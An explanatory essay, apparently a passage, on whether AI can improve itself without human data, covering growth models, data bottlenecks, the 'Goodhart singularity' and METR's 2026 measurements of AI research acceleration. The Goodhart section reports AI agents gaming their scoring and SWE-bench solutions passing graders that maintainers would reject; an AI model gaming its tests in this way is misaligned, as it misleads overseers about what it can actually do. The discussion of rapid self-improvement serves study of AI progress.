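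*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) measures a generation, in Ord's sense, as the whole delay between an improvement in AI and the faster research that results from it. That delay includes the time people need to train the new system, evaluate it and put it to use. Even a highly automated laboratory gains little if its ideas fail their tests or never reach the next model. Developers now often replace a model within months, but this does not guarantee a short generation, because a new model completes one only if it helps to improve its successor.

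The k² compute needed to write each new library could slow down generations of language models if computing power stops growing fast enough. So could experiments that more thinking can't speed up. These are therefore stronger reasons to expect long generations than the length of human ones.

### Predictions that can now be judged

Some of these claims were about the future and can now be checked, nine years after Chollet's essay. He wrote that the AI systems of 2017 were extremely specialised, that all intelligence must be, and that general intelligence does not exist. Present language models are much less specialised than that suggests. Genewein and colleagues list work from 2026 that includes proofs in several branches of mathematics, the translation of 500,000 lines of software into another programming language in under two weeks, and the discovery of nearly a thousand security flaws in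 Linux. They also note remaining weaknesses. For example, a deployed model cannot keep learning as a person does. Such a model could still be called specialised in tasks done with text and computers, but that is a much weaker limit than "specialised" seemed to imply in 2017.

Chollet and Chiang were more accurate about who would build advanced AI. Large organisations built the current models, using the writing of millions of people and tools that took decades to develop. No lone program has rewritten itself into a superhuman intelligence, and no general AI has learned to reason from scratch, the way AlphaGo Zero learned Go. The most general systems began by absorbing human culture. This fits the first premise but doesn't prove it, since developers may have used human text because it was the easiest way to start.

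De Vries objected to Chiang that nobody was trying to develop AI in isolation, a fair point that has become more important. Ord gives examples of AI systems that have found better training methods, designed a faster way to multiply matrices and helped write the code for new AI systems. Civilisation is still what improves AI, as Chiang said, but AI now does some of that work. Chiang's conclusion therefore no longer implies that AI must improve at the pace of human culture.

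How fast progress has been depends partly on how it is measured. Chollet held that civilisation's ability to solve problems had grown only linearly. He thought physics, for example, had advanced about as much from 1900 to 1950 as from 1950 to 2000. Yudkowsky broadly agreed about recent science, though he blamed bureaucracy. He pointed out, however, that the world economy had grown exponentially. Barak thought science was accelerating because it keeps producing better tools for doing science.

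Ord explains that such disputes are hard to settle because the same progress can be correctly described as steady or exponential, depending on how skill is measured, and neither measure is obviously the right one. Chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate on the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. Their odds of beating a fixed opponent have therefore grown roughly exponentially.

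One common measure of progress in AI generally is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete. According to Ord, this length has grown exponentially or even faster in recent years, so Chollet's expectation of roughly linear progress has done badly by this measure. Exponential growth would look linear on a logarithmic scale, but that scale understates how much more useful a model is when it can do a day's work rather than an hour's.

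The argument about imitating human text made the most specific prediction, that broad superhuman ability needs a new culture first, but the exception has turned out to matter as much as the rule. In mathematics, where computers can check the answers, models have proved or helped to prove results that had defeated mathematicians, including the full Riemann hypothesis in November. They did this without an internet's worth of text from superhuman minds. Genewein and colleagues report that reinforcement learning on artificial tasks has begun to use as much computing power as pretraining, or more, so imitation is no longer the only large source of training. The prediction remains untested in subjects where checking is slow.

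Yudkowsky made fewer dated predictions, but he did ask whether an AI with a superhuman brain couldn't "crack the protein folding problem". AlphaFold, a DeepMind program, has since become superhuman at predicting the shapes of proteins. It learned from protein structures that biologists had spent decades measuring. AlphaFold therefore supports both Yudkowsky's view that a machine can go well beyond what people can do with the same data and Chollet's view that a civilisation had to collect the data first.

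## What this means for rapid capability gain

I. J. Good argued that machines could set off an intelligence explosion by designing ever better machines. His argument, which Chollet attacked, doesn't show how fast this would happen, since each new design might need years of work on new chips.

Much of the recent debate is about a narrower version, the *software intelligence explosion*, in which AI improves the algorithms used to build and run AI, and progress accelerates without additional hardware. This definition comes from *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a note by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. Better algorithms let the same computers do more research, which leads to still better algorithms.

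Improvements also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) concluded from past progress that the feedback could be strong enough to outweigh this.

A simple growth model shows how strong it has to be. Let r be the number of times that software doubles in efficiency when the total research done so far doubles. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. If AI does all the research, and does it twice as fast when its software is twice as efficient, the time per doubling changes each time by a factor of

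2^(1/r) / 2.

At r = 1, each doubling takes as long as the last, so growth is exponential. At r = 1.2, each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the last, so progress accelerates. At r = 0.6, each takes 1.59 times as long, so progress slows even though AI does all the work.

### Ceilings, delays and rising costs

Suppose AI's first large improvement beyond the human level takes 12 months, the next takes 6, the one after that takes 3, and so on. Together, the steps take no more than 24 months, however many there are. Physical limits would eventually end such a series, but the example shows how differently various obstacles would affect the outcome.

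| Obstacle | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | All steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 6 | 3 | 1.5 | 24 |
| A ceiling after step 3 | 12 | 6 | 3 | Never | Never |
| One delay of 6 months before step 2 | 12 | 12 | 3 | 1.5 | 30 |
| Every step takes 50% longer | 18 | 9 | 4.5 | 2.25 | 36 |
| Step 1 takes 50% longer, and the handicap then multiplies by 2.5 at each step | 18 | 22.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 | No limit |

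Only the ceiling stops progress. A single delay or a constant 50% handicap postpones later steps by months, but each step is still shorter than the one before, except the step that the delay interrupts. With the growing handicap in the last row, each step takes 25% longer than the one before, so progress continues but there is no explosion.

In this example, each step would otherwise take half as long as the one before, so a handicap that doubled at each step would keep the steps the same length. If the handicap grew by a factor of only 1.5 per step, the steps would take 18, 13.5 and 10.1 months and continue to shrink, though the whole series would take 72 months instead of 24.

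### Training data above the human level

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that dependence on human data would slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it from accelerating. It answers the objection that AI progress has relied on ever more data by pointing out that software progress means getting the same capability from less computation and data, and that researchers can reuse the same data in many experiments. Data quality is a harder problem than data quantity.

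The essay introduces a *human-quality ceiling*, roughly the best training data that a developer could easily derive from human experts or from things people have built. Examples include an expert's step-by-step demonstration of how to design an experiment and a training task that requires AI to rebuild complex software written by engineers. The ceiling is a limit on the data people can supply rather than on what a learner can do.

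Developers have been buying data closer and closer in quality to the best human work. OpenAI reportedly paid over 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models to train its systems. So far, getting better data has mostly meant finding or paying for quality that already existed. Above the human level, AI would have to produce the better data itself, either by spending much longer on each demonstration, as in iterated distillation and amplification, or by inventing tasks harder than any found in existing software, and both methods use scarce computing power.

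A learner can surpass its teacher because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. An expert can already write a problem that she can't solve but whose answer she can check. If the learner solves it, that solution is better than any demonstration she could have given. Forethought still expects improvement to be harder above the human level than below it.

In Forethought's example, AI without a data bottleneck would take 4 months to go from human level to somewhat superhuman, and 1 more month to reach superintelligence. A bottleneck might stretch these to 6 months and 1.5 months. The whole process would then take 7.5 months instead of 5, but the second stage would still take a quarter as long as the first.

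Running out of better human data may also matter less than the argument suggests. In many areas, training data are already close to the best that people can supply, and Forethought thinks it plausible that software progress in those areas has not slowed, though it gives no measurements.

### Techniques that no human text explains

AI also depends on people to explain how to do AI research. Most current language models use a network design called the transformer, and they can work with it well because millions of tutorials, discussions and programs cover it. If an AI invented a replacement, there would be no such body of material, and there might be only the paper in which the AI first described it.

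A good human researcher could learn a lot from that one paper. Language models have much lower *sample efficiency*, meaning they need more examples to learn the same thing. They train on roughly 100,000 to a million times as many pieces of text as a person processes in a lifetime. An AI could therefore match human researchers with the techniques it inherited but do worse than them with those it had just invented.

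Forethought calls this disadvantage the "paradigm tax". AI could overcome it by writing the missing tutorials and examples, or by practising the new technique across thousands of copies. It could also avoid the disadvantage by sticking to familiar techniques, but it would then lose whatever the new ones offered. Once AI learned as efficiently as people do, the disadvantage would largely disappear, because a few good papers would be enough for it to learn a new technique.

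Forethought would be surprised if all the data bottlenecks together made a software explosion take more than twice as long. A reader commenting on the newsletter version objected that accelerating progress without more computing power might be impossible until AI has roughly human sample efficiency. If so, people and AI would have to reach that efficiency by slower means before a software explosion could begin, and it is unknown how long that would take.

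### Whether the handicap stays constant

The claim that progress would keep accelerating rests on a comparison of one step with the next. Above the human level, neither step can draw on better human data, and this makes both harder by about the same proportion. So if the second step would have been faster than the first with such data, it would still be faster without it.

This works for the loss of the stock, which happens once. But the computation needed to make a substitute could still rise from one step to the next. In the earlier calculation about language models, doubling capability quadrupled the computation needed to write the next library. If the original estimates of the step lengths left out this computation, and writing the library took up most of each step, a fourfold rise would more than cancel the halving. If writing were only a small part of each step, the effect would be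 small at first but would grow.

A second problem is that estimates of r based on past progress may include the benefit of moving towards the best human data. Forethought concedes that better data may account for much of the progress that researchers credit to better algorithms. Above the level of the best human data, r could be lower, which would change whether the steps shrink at all.

The estimate of r could instead be too low. Data may become gradually harder to improve as they approach the best human level. This would have increasingly slowed past progress, but the slowdown would end once AI has to make its own data anyway. Forethought mentions this possibility but finds a sudden change at the human level more likely.

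Nobody has measured how the handicap changes with capability, so the factor of 2.5 in the table is only an illustration. Ho and Whitfill of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, think the data and assumptions behind the whole debate are weaker than most people realise, and they call for experiments.

Ordinary AI development provides some evidence of rising costs. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* argues that each further task is becoming more expensive to solve, and that training on one task helps with others only in ways that are hard to predict. But this evidence comes from development led by people, so it doesn't show whether costs would rise faster than a growing workforce of automated researchers could absorb them.

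Forethought considers the need for more computing power a more serious obstacle than any involving data. Some new algorithms help more when developers also train larger models on more data, which requires more computation. If algorithms would improve half as fast with a fixed amount of training computation, the estimate of r halves too. In the growth model above, an r of 1.2 would fall to 0.6, so progress would slow rather than accelerate. Forethought says this "could very plausibly block" a software explosion. The explosion might therefore not happen even if AI no longer needed human teaching.

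### Skills that nobody has written down

Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, doubts that AI could even master AI research without a long period of collecting data. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, reports his reasons. Research involves judging which ideas are promising, coordinating many projects, and running computing clusters the size of small cities. People who do these things well may be unable to explain how, and much of what they know isn't written down.

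Reed considers what would happen if every employee of TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, wore a camera and described their work aloud. He expects that developers would need months of recordings before starting, would fail on the first attempt, and would then have to learn how to use this unfamiliar kind of data. He thinks these delays could add several years to the process.

Forethought calculates that if 1,000 people in each job recorded their work for four months, AI would have about 300 years of experience in every job. That is plenty for a learner as efficient as a person, but far too little for one that needs 100,000 times as much. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how efficiently the AI would learn from the recordings. Developers also have an advantage in AI research that they lack in chipmaking, because the work happens in their own offices, where they can see what the AI gets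 wrong.

Companies might refuse to share what they know. Forethought imagines three firms in the sandwich industry that each earn $1 a year. If all three sell their data to an AI company, the industry earns $9, or $3 per firm if split evenly. If only two sell, the industry earns $5, but the third firm now controls the scarce ingredient and takes $4 of the $5. Each firm therefore has a reason to hold out. Forethought still expects most firms in competitive industries to make deals, for instance by having an AI trained on their data that no rival can use.

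Experts are also scarce. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds training tasks for AI companies, including tasks that teach models to resist hidden malicious instructions. Writing those security tasks takes people who are very good at attacking AI systems, and McIntyre told Transformer that there are only so many of them to hire. He said rushing the work produces "slop". Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the 2025 paper on software explosions, expects money to solve such problems, and AI companies already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data. Higher pay can quickly draw experts away from other work, but it can't quickly produce more people with ten years' experience. AI that could write good tasks would remove the shortage.

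Self-driving cars are the usual precedent for slow learning. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that their developers used a loop of practice and improvement similar to AlphaZero's, but it has taken decades instead of hours because safety limits how fast each round can go. The reply is that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, so an efficient learner needs far less data than driverless cars have used. But a teenager has already spent years learning how objects and people move, and even an excellent new driving system would need road tests before being installed in a million cars. Self-driving cars are therefore better evidence that AI would spread slowly into physical work than that AI research inside a data centre would be slow.

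### The Goodhart singularity

Automated AI research would need some way to tell whether a new model was better than the old one. According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that an AI improving itself inside a sealed data centre would keep getting better at its own tests without getting better at what the tests are supposed to measure. This would be the same kind of over-optimisation that occurs with reward models, but spread over many generations of systems.

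One of his examples is SWE-bench, a set of programming problems from real software projects. Automatic graders accepted many solutions, but the projects' maintainers would have rejected almost half of them. The AI agents that Anthropic assigned to study learning from weak labels also sometimes gamed their scoring.

Reed's deeper objection is that the right data often don't exist. Programming is unusual because the text of a program is the work itself. Text about negotiating or running a company mostly describes the work, so learning from it is like training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. More efficient learning would not help much, since there would be almost nothing to learn from.

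He also doubts that simulation could fill the gap. Whether customers will like a new product depends on choices they haven't made yet, and often on preferences they don't know they have. However intelligent the simulator is, the information it needs appears only after someone offers the product for sale. The same limit applied to the patient who always reported bearable pain, because the data available inside the data centre would be the same whether or not customers were going to like the product.

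The main reply is that the sealed-off AI only needs to find a good way of learning, not learn every job in advance. Forethought gives AlphaZero as an example. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but the procedure that trained it works for both games. Evolution likewise shaped human learning without training it on physics, yet people can learn physics. A developer could develop a learning method using some digital tasks, then test it on very different ones, such as specialised accounting software, and on a few real-world jobs.

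Reed doesn't think an isolated AI could tell a good general learning method from a bad one without a varied set of real problems to test it on. Testing a method on tasks that weren't used to design it makes it harder to overestimate the method, but can't reveal a weakness that none of the tasks exposes. How serious this problem is depends on how much the available tasks have in common with the rest of the world, which neither side has measured.

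The two positions are closer than their titles suggest. Reed says in his subtitle that automating AI research is not sufficient for superintelligence, by which he means ability across all fields. Forethought accepts that AI systems could improve very rapidly at AI research and much more slowly at other work. Both accounts allow for a system that soon surpasses every human programmer and mathematician but still has to learn to run a restaurant by running one.

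### How much AI speeds up AI research

Until recently, this debate had little direct evidence. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its researchers. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

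The main measure was the company's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If that means 80% of the extra speed, the rate without AI's help would have been only about 1.2 times its earlier level.

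There are several reasons for caution. METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the conclusion. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included all developers' models. Anthropic's earlier models may have scored below their real ability, which would make later progress look faster. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to account for much of the acceleration.

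Anthropic employees who used the best internal model reported far larger individual gains, saying on average that it made them 12 times as productive. METR treated these informal answers as very weak evidence, but they need not contradict a doubling for the whole company. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the whole would go about twice as fast. Even if AI did its 55% instantly, the whole would go only 2.2 times as fast, so further gains would have to come mostly from speeding up the other 45%.

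A doubling is also close to what Forethought expected once AI alone could do as much research as people alone. It roughly estimated that ten times as much thinking would make software progress about three times as fast and overall AI progress about twice as fast. Anthropic has not reached that point. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish notes METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. Either AI has begun to speed up research earlier than the estimate implied, or the benchmark index exaggerates the gain.

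### Long tasks and real research

Later in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported METR's tests of publicly available models. METR had originally found that the length of task the best models could complete doubled every four months. The new tests added tasks that take people far longer, and *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

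According to Newsroom America, models did worse than people at tasks that depend on judgement, such as grading philosophical arguments. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, its staff found none of the designs useful.

Agents' results on work inside AI companies look less impressive than their benchmark results. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, also from November, estimates how often agents completed its researchers' tasks without help. From March to October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

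Naam estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of only about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's benchmark are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards to allow for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Part of the gap comes from how people estimate task times. METR's times come from generally skilled programmers, and an expert in the particular field may be up to ten times as fast.

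A narrower experiment from July compared agents with people on equal budgets. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, they had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that a further 1% improvement took about 16 hours of human work, worth around $2,500. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on an already very fast version. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the two best models improved it by about 1% and 1.5%, and that people became the better value at a budget no higher than $3,300.

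This task has an excellent verifier, since a clock measures the result. The agents still had trouble, because people had already found the easy improvements over thousands of hours of work. This is a small example of improvements becoming harder to find as research advances. But the models in the experiment are now out of date, and one small, heavily studied problem may not be typical of AI research.

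### The work that people still do

The work left to humans is largely deciding what to aim for and judging whether the result is any good. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* says that agents still struggle with research judgement and planning experiments, and that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct. Anthropic's researchers likewise use AI mainly as an assistant. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since more code isn't always better.

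AI's failure to design useful tests is especially relevant to whether it still needs human teachers. Developers use tests of AI ability to decide which changes to keep, so the tests are part of the teaching signal for the next generation. If AI can do the work that a test measures but can't write a good test, people are still supplying the targets. If this weakness lasts, it would turn a sealed-off explosion into Reed's Goodhart singularity.

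Epoch AI also cautions that the clearest evidence of acceleration comes from programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Progress may not have sped up as much in abilities that are harder to check, including some that a company would need to do without its human researchers.

The 2026 measurements show that AI can speed up AI research before it can do the research alone, but not how well it would do without human data. Current systems learned AI research from an enormous amount of human writing, and they still work on methods explained in that writing. METR saw no sign that a shortage of data, algorithms or computing power would seriously slow progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this conclusion, and its view of these bottlenecks had changed several times during the study.

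One doubling of research speed doesn't show whether further doublings will come sooner or later than the last. According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, published speed estimates for Anthropic rose from at least 1.5 to about 1.7 and then 1.9 within weeks. But the last increase came from adding unreleased models to the calculation, so these figures don't show a steady rise in speed over those weeks. An explosion requires each step to take less time than the one before, whereas if research simply continued at twice the old speed, every step that used to take 12 months would take 6.
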